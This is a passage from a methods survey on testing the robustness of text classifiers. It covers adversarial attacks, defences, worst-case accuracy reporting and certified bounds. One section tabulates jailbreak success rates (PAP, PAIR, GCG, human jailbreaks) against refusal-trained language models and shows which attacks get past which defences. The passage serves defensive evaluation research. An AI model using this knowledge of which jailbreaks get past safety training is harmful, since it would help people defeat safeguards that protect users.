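Adversarial data augmentation adds finished adversarial examples to the training set. RanMASK makes many copies of a text with random words hidden and combines the model's answers on them. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that perturbs word vectors. FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' variant, removes FreeLB's limit on the size of the perturbation. Each step moves the vectors by at most the step length $\alpha$, so after $t$ steps the perturbation can be as large as $t\alpha$. More steps therefore let the training explore a larger region. Li and colleagues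 used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB.

FreeLB++ came first in five of the six columns, but under BERT-Attack on AG News it came seventh of the 11 defences, behind ordinary FreeLB. With 1,000 test articles, the two-point gap to FreeLB could be due to chance, but the gap of nearly eight points to RanMASK is probably real. Testing with TextFooler alone would have made FreeLB++ look like the clear winner on AG News.

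Li and colleagues also tested how defences such as SAFER combine their answers. When SAFER averages the scores from its altered copies, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News is 31.8%. When each copy votes for a label and SAFER reports the share of votes as its confidence, accuracy rises to 78.6%. Li and colleagues didn't consider this a real improvement, because nearly all the copies tend to vote the same way. Replacing one word therefore usually doesn't change the reported confidence, and TextFooler can't identify which replacements help. They recommended averaging the scores when comparing defences. Three years later, Raina and colleagues found the same weakness in TextFooler with their overconfident classifier.

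Two later papers, Wang and Lin's benchmark and PURE, use similar measures and draw on TextDefender, the code that Li and colleagues published. But they run the attacks at TextAttack's default settings, without the shared limits on edits and queries, so readers can't compare their figures with the 2021 ones.

### The 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin considered the 2021 comparison too narrow because it covered only two classification datasets and one model. In January 2025 they published results for six datasets and four models. SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes contain sentences from film reviews, MRPC contains pairs of sentences that may be paraphrases, and SciTail pairs scientific statements with texts that may imply them. SIQA and CSQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The models were BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, with 109 million to 567 million parameters. Wang and Lin ran the attacks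 on whole test sets instead of samples, except for SIQA and CSQA, whose test answers aren't public.

Wang and Lin limited the comparison to defences that work on any task and need no list of synonyms, which ruled out DNE and SAFER. They also left out FreeLB++, the 2021 winner, and ran ordinary FreeLB for five steps. Seven existing defences remained. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT perturb word vectors during training. Flooding-X stops the training loss from falling below a set level. Standard and adversarial label smoothing train the model to be less than fully confident in the correct label. Training-time temperature scaling (TTSO), proposed by Raina and colleagues, divides the model's scores by 10 during training. Wang and Lin added their own variant, TTSO++.

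The paper mentions three attacks but names and reports results for only two, TextFooler and TextBugger. The table gives BERT's accuracy, in percent, on two of the datasets.

| Defence | SST-2, no attack | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, TextBugger | MRPC, no attack | MRPC, TextFooler | MRPC, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.54 | 6.59 | 28.08 | 84.40 | 2.32 | 3.25 |
| PGD | 92.64 | 8.73 | 34.27 | 84.06 | 9.86 | 11.25 |
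| FreeLB | 91.98 | 8.57 | 31.80 | 85.45 | 11.48 | 11.65 |
| TAVAT | 92.64 | 10.71 | 34.32 | 84.29 | 8.70 | 10.43 |
| Flooding-X | 89.84 | 11.64 | 30.37 | 82.67 | 7.48 | 7.88 |
| Label smoothing | 91.76 | 12.25 | 39.21 | 84.52 | 6.32 | 7.36 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21 | 15.54 | 39.37 | 82.96 | 5.97 | 7.83 |
| TTSO | 91.71 | 41.63 | 50.85 | 83.77 | 41.62 | 39.71 |
| TTSO++ | 91.76 | 43.27 | 53.27 | 83.48 | 42.49 | 40.92 |

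TTSO++ came first in all 32 combinations of model, attack and dataset outside the common-sense tests, and TTSO came second in 31 of them. Both also add little training time. Training RoBERTa with TTSO++ on SST-2 took 1.1 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 6.3 times for PGD. The advantage was smaller on the common-sense tests. On SIQA, TTSO++ raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 57.98% to 63.01%, while TAVAT reached 62.33%.

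The lead of TTSO++ over TTSO averages about 1.5 points across the 32 combinations, and its source is unclear. TTSO++ replaces the fixed temperature of 10 with

$$T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. With two classes, entropy is at most about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), so $T$ never rises above 10.35. It is hard to see why such a small adjustment would help so consistently.

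Both methods lead everything else by a far larger margin, which would be an important result if it held up under stronger attacks. Both methods change how the model's confidence behaves, and both attacks use that confidence to choose replacements. Raina and colleagues had shown that an attacker should rescale a model's scores before trusting a failed attack. Wang and Lin discuss this finding but report no attack with rescaled scores. The improvement may well be genuine, since the researchers who exposed the problem also proposed TTSO as a way to gain real robustness. The benchmark can't confirm it, because neither attack could adjust for the change in confidence.

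### Attacks that the defence has not trained on

A defence that trains on adversarial examples may only learn to recognise the style of one attack. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) observed that most earlier papers had tested such defences only against the attack that produced the training examples. Yoo and Qi used one attack for training and four others for testing.

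Adversarial training requires a fast attack, so Yoo and Qi built one called A2T. TextFooler ranks words by deleting them one at a time, whereas A2T ranks them all with a single gradient computation. A2T also uses a smaller model to check sentence similarity. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took A2T 5,988 seconds and TextFooler 17,268. Yoo and Qi trained each model for one pass over the ordinary data and three passes with adversarial examples added. For each of those three passes, they generated adversarial examples equal in number to 20% of the training set.

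The table gives attack success rates against BERT, in percent, after ordinary training and after training with A2T. PSO is a particle-swarm attack that takes its candidates from HowNet.

| Attack | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T, used in training | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
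| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

Yoo and Qi emphasise that the training helped against attacks it hadn't used. Counting RoBERTa and a second version of A2T, attack success rates fell in 59 of 64 cases. On IMDB the protection carried over well, especially to PSO. On SNLI, however, A2T's success rate fell by almost 38 points, while the rates for the other four attacks fell by between 0.8 and 5.3 points. The SNLI model would have looked fairly robust if tested only with A2T, but TextFooler still fooled it on 92.2% of the texts.

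The same paper shows why researchers run new attacks on each defended model. In Yoo and Qi's test, the model trained with A2T correctly classified 93.96% of 1,000 TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinary IMDB model. But when TextFooler attacked the A2T model directly, it found new mistakes and succeeded on 66.0% of the reviews. Testing on a fixed collection of adversarial texts, such as *Adversarial GLUE*, doesn't include this search for new mistakes.

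### Starting from the model instead of the attack

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, raise a different objection to the usual experiment. They argue that it grew out of a contest between designers of attacks and defences, and that people who want to use a model learn very little from it. Someone told that a classifier has 62.87% accuracy under BERT-Attack still doesn't know what kinds of input it will get wrong.

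The RobTest toolkit starts from eight kinds of change that a model should handle. Three affect characters: typing errors, lookalike characters, and misspellings that sound right. Three affect words: synonyms, words that fit the context, and different inflections such as "watched" for "watch". The last two rearrange a sentence's syntax or add irrelevant text at the end. RobTest also labels each kind by who is likely to produce it. Ordinary users make typing errors, for example, but only an attacker would add "True is not False" to the end of a film review.

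For each kind of change, RobTest reports two scores. The worst-case score is the share of texts for which the model classifies every altered version correctly. The average score is the share of altered versions that the model classifies correctly. Chen and colleagues tested a RoBERTa classifier that had 95.3% accuracy on unaltered texts. They generated at least 100 versions of every text by fixed rules, without using the model's scores. At the smallest degree of change, the average score was 90.1% and the worst-case score was 35.5%. An attacker with a hundred attempts would therefore usually succeed, even though an ordinary user who makes a few mistakes would rarely notice a problem.

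RobTest repeats the test at several degrees of change, because Chen and colleagues expect lightly altered texts to keep their meaning more often. (Their annotators had judged at most 31.5% of the examples from any of three common types of attack to be valid.) It then combines the scores, starting with the heaviest changes:

$$V_t = 0.5\,V_{t-1} + 0.5\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the score at the current degree and $V_1 = \theta_1$. The lightest changes come last, so they make up half of the final result. In the RoBERTa example, the worst-case scores from heaviest to lightest were 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 2.1, 13.5 and 35.5, which combine to 21.4.

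This gives a user much more information than a column headed "TextFooler". It also makes ranking harder, because one model may handle typing errors better while another handles synonyms better. That may be one reason both Wang and Lin, and the PURE paper, still report one column per attack.

### The case for a handful of attacks

The usual experiment is quick enough for almost any research group to run. In Yoo and Qi's tests, TextFooler took just under five hours on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The attacks work on any classifier that returns scores, so a researcher can test a new defence and compare it with ten older ones the same day. Adapting an attack to each of those ten would take far longer, and the result would depend on the researcher's skill.

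Running several attacks also catches some defences that resist only one kind of change. For example, the PURE paper reports results on MRPC for DNE, a defence that trains on combinations of synonyms. DNE had the highest accuracy of all the defences under TextFooler (21.97%) and PWWS (19.19%), which both replace words. Under TextBugger, which can also misspell them, its accuracy was 4.70%, hardly better than the undefended model's 3.25%. This weakness is obvious from the separate results but not from the average over all three attacks, which puts DNE almost level with PURE.

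The experiments are less reproducible than one would expect from their shared library. Wang and Lin's benchmark and the PURE paper have the same first and last authors, and both test Flooding-X with BERT on SST-2. Flooding-X raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.59% to 11.64% in the benchmark, but lowered it from 6.32% to 4.12% in the PURE paper. Both papers used TextAttack's default settings, so the difference probably comes from how the defended model was trained. The two Flooding-X results differ by about 7.5 points, which is more than many of the gaps that determine how defences are ranked.

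The two papers differ far more on the common-sense tests. On SIQA, TextFooler reduced an undefended RoBERTa's accuracy from 71.24% to 57.98% in the benchmark, and an undefended BERT's from 61.51% to 3.68% in the PURE paper. The models are different, but on SST-2 and MRPC they ended within four points of each other under TextFooler. TextFooler also used about 16 queries per question in the benchmark and 42 in the PURE paper, which suggests it was allowed to change more of the text in the PURE paper. Although both papers call the attack TextFooler, their results probably come from two different tests.

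## What can a set of attacks show, and what can it miss?

When a paper reports a model's accuracy separately under TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, readers can't tell whether the attacks fooled the model on the same texts or different ones, which can matter more than any of the three figures.

Suppose a model classifies ten texts correctly and is then tested with three attacks on those texts. An attack "breaks" a text if it finds a permitted version that the model misclassifies.

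| Attack | Texts it breaks | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| C | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 60% |

The score in every column is 60%, and so is the average. But an attacker who can run all three attacks breaks eight of the ten texts, leaving only texts 9 and 10, or 20%. This 20% is the per-example worst case, which counts a text as robust only if every attack fails on it.

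Let $r_a(x)$ be 1 if the model still classifies text $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. With $n$ texts and $m$ attacks, the three ways to summarise the results are

$$\text{per-example worst case} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a r_a(x),$$

$$\text{worst column} = \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x r_a(x),$$

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x r_a(x).$$

The per-example worst case and the worst column differ only in the order of the steps. Calculating the per-example worst case means choosing the most damaging attack for each text, then averaging over the texts. Calculating the worst column means averaging over the texts for each attack, then choosing the most damaging attack for the whole test set. The per-example worst case is never higher than the worst column, which is never higher than the average. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the per-example worst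 case because it is strictly more informative than a figure for each attack.

Even the 20% is an upper bound on true robustness, since a fourth attack might break text 9 or 10. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, describes its AutoAttack results as an upper bound for the same reason.

The average can also rank defences in the wrong order. Suppose each of the three attacks succeeds against a second model on texts 1 to 5 and no others. The second model scores 50% in every column and on average, which looks worse than the first model's 60%. But its per-example worst case is also 50%, while the first model's is 20%.

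Adding a weak attack can make a model look better on average. If a fourth attack breaks the first model only on text 9, the model's accuracy under that attack is 90%, which raises its average from 60% to 67.5% even though its per-example worst case falls from 20% to 10%.

### How much do the columns leave open?

Readers who have only the columns can still work out a range for the per-example worst case. Let $c$ be the model's clean accuracy and $R_a$ its accuracy under attack $a$, so that attack $a$ breaks a share $c - R_a$ of the texts. Together, the attacks break at least as many texts as the most successful one does alone. They break the most texts if no two of them break the same one, in which case the shares add up. Therefore

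$$\max\Big(0,\; c - \sum_a (c - R_a)\Big) \;\le\; \text{per-example worst case} \;\le\; \min_a R_a.$$

In the example, each of the three attacks breaks 40% of the texts, so the share that survives all three can range from 0% to 60%. It is 60% if all three attacks break texts 1 to 4. Because the shares add up to 120%, the attacks can also break every text between them, as they do if the first breaks texts 1 to 4, the second 5 to 8 and the third 7 to 10.

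Published tables leave similarly wide ranges for per-example worst-case accuracy. For BERT on SST-2, PURE's results under three attacks average 37.85%, but the worst case could be anywhere from 0% to 30.37%. For TTSO++, the best defence in the benchmark by Wang and Lin, results under two attacks on the same task and model give a range of 4.78% to 43.27%.

Which defence does better can also depend on the attack. On SST-2 in that benchmark, BERT trained with PGD on its word vectors did better than Flooding-X under TextBugger but worse under TextFooler. Carlini and colleagues warn against such mixed comparisons. The per-example worst case would show which defence is better against this pair of attacks, but nobody can compute it from the columns.

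The true value may often lie near the top of the range. Carlini and colleagues observe that the worst single attack usually comes very close to the per-example worst case. Croce and Hein's results on image classifiers fit this fairly well. Against the PGD-trained model, for example, the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks came within a quarter of a percentage point of the result for all four together.

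Attacks on large language models can overlap much less. *MixAT* (2025) proposes a way to train such models to refuse harmful requests. An attack succeeds here if it rewrites or extends a request so that the model complies. The paper reports an "At Least One Attack Success Rate", the share of requests on which any attack succeeds. This equals 100% minus the per-example worst case. The table gives success rates, in percent, for versions of Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The averages are calculated from the six columns before them.

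| Defence | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG | Human jailbreaks | Average | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 90.8 | 100.0 |
| R2D2 | 65.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 23.3 | 77.5 |
| CAT | 40.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 22.9 | 70.0 |
| PAP-AT | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 22.9 | 77.5 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 15.0 |

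Against CAT, a defence that trains on perturbed word vectors, no single attack succeeded on more than 42.5% of requests, but 70% of requests succeeded under at least one attack. Plain requests with no attack succeeded 2.5% of the time, too rarely to explain the gap. On average, R2D2, CAT and PAP-AT each stop more than three quarters of attacks, but an attacker who tried every tested attack on each request would still succeed on at least 70% of requests. Every score is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be with 40 test requests. Small differences therefore mean little, but the gap for CAT would be 11 requests.

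### Attacks that break the same texts

Carlini and colleagues write that no attack is strongest against every model, because each relies on particular assumptions about the model. They therefore recommend a diverse set of attacks and warn that adding near copies is of little use. Their example is the Basic Iterative Method, an image attack that is almost the same as PGD without the random starting point, so running both adds little to running one.

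The diversity of the attacks affects how many texts survive them all. If three attacks each break 40% of the texts, 60% survive when all three break the same ones, but about 22% ($0.6^3$) survive when the attacks succeed independently of each other.

An attack can be redundant even if it isn't a near copy of any other. In the ten-text example, B shares half of its successes with A and the other half with C, and the accuracy in its column is as low as in theirs. But A and C together break texts 1 to 8, so removing B leaves the per-example worst case at 20%. Researchers can find redundant attacks by counting the texts that only one attack breaks. Here, A and C each break two such texts, and B breaks none.

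Scionis and colleagues choose their image attacks in a similar way. They start with an empty ensemble and repeatedly give more queries to the attack that, per extra query, moves the combined result closest to the best known one. Some attacks in their ensembles get only 100 or 200 of a possible 1,000 queries, because more would rarely improve the result. Text researchers could use the same procedure, measuring improvement by the number of newly broken texts.

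The usual suites of text attacks are less diverse than they look. TextFooler and TextBugger share one source of synonyms, and BAE and BERT-Attack share another. All four, like PWWS, use much the same greedy search, guided by the model's confidence.

Attacks with different candidate sets catch some weaknesses. DNE had looked like the strongest defence on MRPC under two synonym attacks, but it proved weak against TextBugger's misspellings. However, a defence that disturbs the model's confidence could weaken every attack in the suite at once. Raina and colleagues' overconfident classifier and the voting version of SAFER both looked much more robust because TextFooler could no longer identify which replacements helped. If the other attacks fail on the same texts for the same reason, the per-example worst case will also overstate robustness.

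For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues recommend at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that uses only the predicted label. The usual text suites contain several gradient-free attacks but no label-only attack. Carlini and colleagues also suggest looking for individual inputs on which an attack with less information succeeds and one with more information fails. There should be very few of these inputs, and a large number is a sign that the better-informed attack isn't working properly.

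### Six defended models and eight attacks

Hou and colleagues ran eight attacks on the same six defended versions of BERT. Their results are some of the best data for testing whether a suite of text attacks will miss weaknesses if it lacks a strong attack, and whether a single strong attack would be enough. The table gives attack success rates on SST-2, in percent.

| Defence | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE | Greedy | HotFlip | BBA | GBDA | TextGrad |
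|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.84 | 86.44 | 86.62 | 87.79 | 56.07 | 85.96 | 85.70 | 93.51 |
| Data augmentation | 81.20 | 84.77 | 85.90 | 86.20 | 47.11 | 90.00 | 83.40 | 93.81 |
| MixADA | 81.56 | 84.47 | 86.90 | 85.30 | 49.26 | 88.37 | 86.12 | 93.72 |
| PGD on word vectors | 74.30 | 81.38 | 83.22 | 80.79 | 40.87 | 78.94 | 83.87 | 89.00 |
| FreeLB | 71.99 | 79.45 | 79.86 | 78.57 | 23.84 | 83.61 | 67.35 | 92.20 |
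| InfoBERT | 80.19 | 86.52 | 86.22 | 87.40 | 48.79 | 84.86 | 83.50 | 93.00 |
| ASCC | 83.46 | 83.33 | 83.46 | 80.52 | 61.55 | 91.69 | 27.71 | 92.00 |

MixADA adds mixtures of training examples to data augmentation. InfoBERT combines perturbed vectors with extra training terms from information theory, and ASCC trains on blends of the vectors for a word's synonyms.

The results for ASCC show how misleading a single attack can be. GBDA succeeds on only 27.71% of its texts, about 40 points lower than against the next most robust defence, so a researcher who tested only with GBDA would think ASCC was by far the best of the six. BBA succeeds on 91.69%, its highest rate against any of the defences, so testing only with BBA would make ASCC look like the worst. GBDA's low success rate is odd because, unlike the other attacks, it has no fixed limit on edits. It may do badly because it feeds the model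 blends of word vectors during its search, and ASCC trains the model on such blends. GBDA also did badly against ASCC on RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. It succeeded on 34.70% of the texts, compared with at least 67% for each of the other five defences.

The results for FreeLB support the first claim. It lowers TextFooler's success rate by 11 points from that on the undefended model, but TextGrad's by only 1.3. Across all six defences, TextGrad succeeds on between 89.00% and 93.81% of texts, and two of the defended models do slightly worse against it than the undefended one. The search also matters a lot. Against FreeLB, HotFlip succeeds on 23.84% of texts and TextGrad on 92.20%, although both draw on the same kind of candidates.

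However, these comparisons are between single attacks, and the claim is about suites. TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE succeed against FreeLB on 71.99%, 79.45% and 79.86% of texts. Together they must break at least 79.86% of the texts and could break all of them, a range that includes TextGrad's 92.20%. So the table doesn't show that the three older attacks combined would have missed anything TextGrad found. A list of the texts each attack broke would show whether they did, without further experiments. The first claim is better supported where all the attacks in a suite share a flaw, such as reliance on confidence scores.

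The SST-2 results also support the second claim, as TextGrad has the highest success rate against all six defences. Hou and colleagues write that TextGrad was again the best in every setting on RTE, but their figures include two exceptions. GBDA had a higher success rate against data augmentation (81.81% vs 80.12%) and InfoBERT (84.18% vs 82.58%). These leads are small, and may be because GBDA has no edit limit.

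A single strong attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness. Once TextGrad has made a model misclassify altered versions of about nine tenths of the texts it originally classified correctly, other attacks can lower the model's accuracy only a little further. This assumes that the altered texts keep their labels, which Hou and colleagues' small human study makes doubtful. Relying on one attack is much harder to justify when that attack fails, because another may succeed.

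### What if the defence trains on the standard attack?

Hou and colleagues also used TextGrad to train two models, one with ordinary adversarial training and one with TRADES, a variant that balances robustness against clean accuracy. They ran TextGrad for 5 iterations with one restart in training and for 20 iterations with up to ten restarts in testing, so the models faced a stronger version of the attack than they had trained on. The table gives accuracy on SST-2, in percent.

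| Training | No attack | TextFooler | BAE | BERT-Attack | TextGrad | *Adversarial GLUE* | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.14 | 15.98 | 12.47 | 12.63 | 6.04 | 30.55 | 15.53 |
| PGD on word vectors | 92.31 | 23.72 | 15.49 | 12.52 | 10.15 | 36.80 | 19.73 |
| FreeLB | 93.52 | 26.19 | 18.84 | 14.66 | 7.30 | 27.77 | 18.96 |
| ASCC | 87.94 | 14.55 | 14.55 | 14.66 | 7.02 | 40.27 | 18.21 |
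| TextFooler | 88.16 | 49.70 | 19.82 | 20.81 | 16.03 | 54.86 | 32.24 |
| TextGrad | 80.40 | 33.94 | 41.13 | 27.62 | 50.58 | 53.47 | 41.34 |
| TextGrad with TRADES | 81.49 | 35.53 | 39.43 | 32.02 | 55.91 | 51.38 | 42.85 |

TextGrad is the strongest of the four attacks in the first five rows and the weakest in the last two. The model trained with TextGrad keeps 50.58% accuracy under TextGrad but only 27.62% under BERT-Attack, an attack from 2020. If researchers had agreed on TextGrad as their only test, this model's measured accuracy under attack would have been almost twice its accuracy under BERT-Attack. The model trained with TextFooler also does much better against the attack used in its training, with 49.70% accuracy under TextFooler and 16.03% under TextGrad.

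Training with TextGrad raised accuracy under BERT-Attack from 12.63% to 27.62%, though clean accuracy fell by almost 13 points. The protection was much stronger against TextGrad itself than against the other attacks.

The table of language-model defences contains a similar pair. R2D2 trains on GCG, which appends a string of optimised tokens to a request. GCG never succeeded against it, but PAP, which rephrases the request, succeeded 65% of the time. PAP-AT trains on PAP's rephrasings, and PAP succeeded against it 2.5% of the time, while GCG succeeded 55% of the time. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the attack used in training, even if it was the strongest one known. That attack is probably no longer the strongest against a model that has learned to resist it.

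Adversarial training with PGD held up better for images, where AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model by only about three points. One likely reason is that all of AutoAttack's parts search the same permitted set as PGD. TextGrad and BERT-Attack search different sets, and TextGrad's part-of-speech rule and filter for opposites exclude some changes that BERT-Attack allows. Some of the 23-point gap may therefore come from changes that TextGrad's rules excluded from training. Running both searches on one shared list of candidates would show how much.

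Another problem with the published average is that it includes *Adversarial GLUE*, a fixed collection whose column covers different inputs from the other four. No text has a result in all five columns, so a per-example worst case across them would be meaningless. The collection also includes TextFooler examples, which favours the model trained with TextFooler. Without this column, the average for the model trained with TextGrad falls from 41.34% to 38.32%. Its per-example worst case across the other four columns is at most 27.62% and, from the column results alone, could be as low as zero. The average mostly distorts how robust the models look here, since it still ranks all seven in the same order as their lowest attack column does.

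### Do recent papers report the worst case?

MixAT, a defence paper, reports the per-example worst case. Other recent papers on text defences, including Wang and Lin's benchmark and the PURE paper, report separate results for each attack, sometimes with an average. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025), which defends classifiers by rewriting their inputs, reports accuracy for each attack strategy. *AdaptDel* (2025), which is mainly about provable robustness, also includes empirical tests and reports robust accuracy for each of five attacks. These are only a few papers, so others may well report the worst case too.

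AdaptDel also shows why the definition of a robust text matters. Each attack may use up to 3,000 queries and two hours per text, and the paper counts a text as robust if the attack fails or runs out of time. This rule is reasonable, but a slow defence could score well just by making attacks run out of time. AdaptDel's robust accuracy also excludes texts that the model misclassified before any attack, so it isn't comparable with figures calculated over the whole test set.

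*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also counts an input as successfully attacked if any of the attacks causes an error, although it is a benchmark and doesn't propose a defence. It covers decision models, which read instructions and an input and directly return a choice, a judgement or a score. Lan and colleagues attacked a model called Jev by changing characters, words, whole sentences and sensor readings, and built 10,093 altered inputs from 1,332 originals. For 69.7% of the originals that Jev had answered correctly, at least one altered version produced an error.

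They then had two other language models answer each altered input without seeing the reference answer. When they counted only altered inputs for which both models gave the reference answer, the rate fell to 36.6%. On NevIR, a test where the model selects a relevant passage, it fell from 98.0% to 20.4%.

The per-example worst case is especially sensitive to invalid texts, because one invalid version is enough to mark an original as broken. With an average of more than seven versions per original, even careful attacks will produce some invalid ones. But the 36.6% may be too low, since a valid but difficult input can fool one of the two checking models and drop out of the count.

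The check also changed how the models ranked. Lan and colleagues gave the same altered inputs to five models besides Jev. Before the check, the attack success rate was lowest for one of these, Bosun, at 38.9%. After the check, Bosun's rate was 22.5%, the second highest of the six. The ranking is rough either way, because each model's rate covers only the inputs it had answered correctly. The five models also had an advantage over Jev, because nobody had optimised the inputs against them.

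Randomness can inflate the count too. If a model answers a given input correctly 98% of the time, ten attempts on the unaltered input have about an 18% chance of producing at least one error. Lan and colleagues guarded against this by rerunning the unaltered inputs. In all 16 groups of sources, the combined attacks produced errors on more of Jev's inputs than the reruns did.

### What should a paper report?

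A paper that tests a defence with several attacks should run them all on the same texts and publish the result of every attack on every text. For 1,000 texts and five attacks, this would be a table of 5,000 zeros and ones. Readers could then count the texts on which at least one attack succeeds, see which attacks are redundant, and add the results of a new attack later. Researchers already have these individual results when they calculate the overall figure for each attack.

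The paper itself should include:

- clean accuracy and the per-example worst case, both as shares of the whole test set, with the worst case labelled as an upper bound
- accuracy under each attack, and the number of texts that only that attack breaks
- the settings of each attack, including its candidate set, its limits on edits and queries, and the treatment of attacks that run out of time
- the share of successful altered texts that keep their correct label according to human readers, and the worst case after removing those that don't
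- the attack used in training, if there was one, and the worst case without it.

The attacks behind a single worst-case figure should also fit a single threat model. For DNE, the per-example worst case over TextFooler and PWWS would test its claim to resist synonym substitution. A second figure that includes TextBugger would measure how well the model resists an attacker who can also misspell words. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about images when they say that comparing defences designed for different norms isn't meaningful.

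They also prefer testing a defence against a few different attacks, each carefully tuned to it, to testing it against many similar attacks that nobody has adapted. They warn that a defence could satisfy every item on their checklist and still be completely ineffective, and the same is true of the list above.

Researchers who only need the worst case can save time by running the attacks one after another and dropping each text once an attack has broken it. In the ten-text example, A would run on ten texts, B on the six that remain and C on the last four, which makes 20 runs instead of 30. But B and C would then not have results for every text, so the researchers couldn't show which attacks are redundant.

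## Can exhaustive search or proof reveal what attacks miss?

A suite of attacks gives only an upper bound on robustness. If the candidate set is fixed, a researcher can in principle find the true figure by checking every permitted text.

Suppose a review has six replaceable words, each with four options including the original. There are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ versions, and a classifier that handles 1,000 texts per second can check them all in about four seconds. If it labels every version correctly, no attack restricted to these candidates can succeed on this review. With 40 such words there are about $10^{24}$ versions, and the same classifier would need about 38 trillion years.

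Limiting the number of changes helps a lot. If the attacker may replace at most two of the 40 words, only 7,141 versions remain.

### Checking every text

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, used limits of this kind to compare an attack with the exact answer. They trained small convolutional networks on SST, a dataset of film-review sentences, and allowed up to three changes per sentence. The attacker could swap words for synonyms in one experiment, and replace characters with their neighbours on an American keyboard in the other. The table gives accuracy in percent.

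| Training | Characters: no attack | HotFlip | Every text | Words: no attack | HotFlip | Every text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| Random changes added | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 |
| Adversarial, with HotFlip | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| Certified | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

With character changes, the adversarially trained model looked almost unaffected by HotFlip, but nearly half of the test sentences had a version that fooled the model and that HotFlip missed. Part of the reason is that the model had trained on HotFlip. But HotFlip also missed 26 points' worth of errors on the normal model, which hadn't trained on it. With synonyms, HotFlip missed only one or two points' worth. A sentence had at most 5,136 permitted versions in the synonym experiment and up to 1,436,026 in the character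 experiment, so a weak search could miss many more of them when characters were changed.

Some of the missed errors were simple. HotFlip failed on "you've seen them a million times", although changing "seen" to "sern" flipped the label. An attack that tried every single-character change would have found this error, so a suite of attacks might have done much better than HotFlip alone.

### Putting the candidates in a box

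For longer texts, researchers need a proof that covers all the versions at once. Interval bound propagation (IBP) encloses the vectors of a word's candidate replacements in a box, calculates limits on how far the network's outputs can vary over that box, and checks whether the correct class always scores highest.

Let $\phi(w)_j$ be the $j$-th number in the vector of word $w$, and $C_i$ the options at position $i$. The box runs from $\ell_j$ to $u_j$ in each direction:

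$$\ell_j = \min_{w \in C_i} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_j = \max_{w \in C_i} \phi(w)_j.$$

In the invented example from earlier sections, "good" has the vector (0.5, 0.5), "solid" (1.0, 0.4) and "decent" (0.4, 1.3). The first number therefore lies between 0.4 and 1.0, and the second between 0.4 and 1.3. Now take a new classifier with one small layer,

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ a + b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ b - a),$$

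which labels the review positive if $h_1 - 0.5\,h_2$ is above zero.

The smallest possible $h_1$ is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and the largest is 2.3. The smallest possible $h_2$ is 0, because the smallest $b$ minus the largest $a$ is −0.6, which the layer turns into 0. The largest possible $h_2$ is the largest $b$ minus the smallest $a$, which is 0.9. So the final score can't fall below 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.35. Since it is always positive, we have certified all three words without running the classifier on any of them.

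If the classifier used $h_1 - h_2$ instead, the lower bound would be 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and the proof would fail, even though the actual scores are all positive: 1.0 for "good", 1.4 for "solid" and 0.8 for "decent". The bound is too pessimistic because it combines a value of $h_1$ that requires $b = 0.4$ with a value of $h_2$ that requires $b = 1.3$, and no word has both. Errors like this build up from layer to layer, so the bounds get looser as networks get deeper.

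A full review has one box per position, and all the boxes go through the network together. Huang and colleagues say this takes as much computation as two forward passes, however many texts the boxes contain.

Developers can also train a model to make these proofs succeed. They minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss $L$ and the upper bound $\bar{L}$ that the boxes give for the worst case:

$$(1 - \kappa)\,L + \kappa\,\bar{L}.$$

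### How much could an attack have missed?

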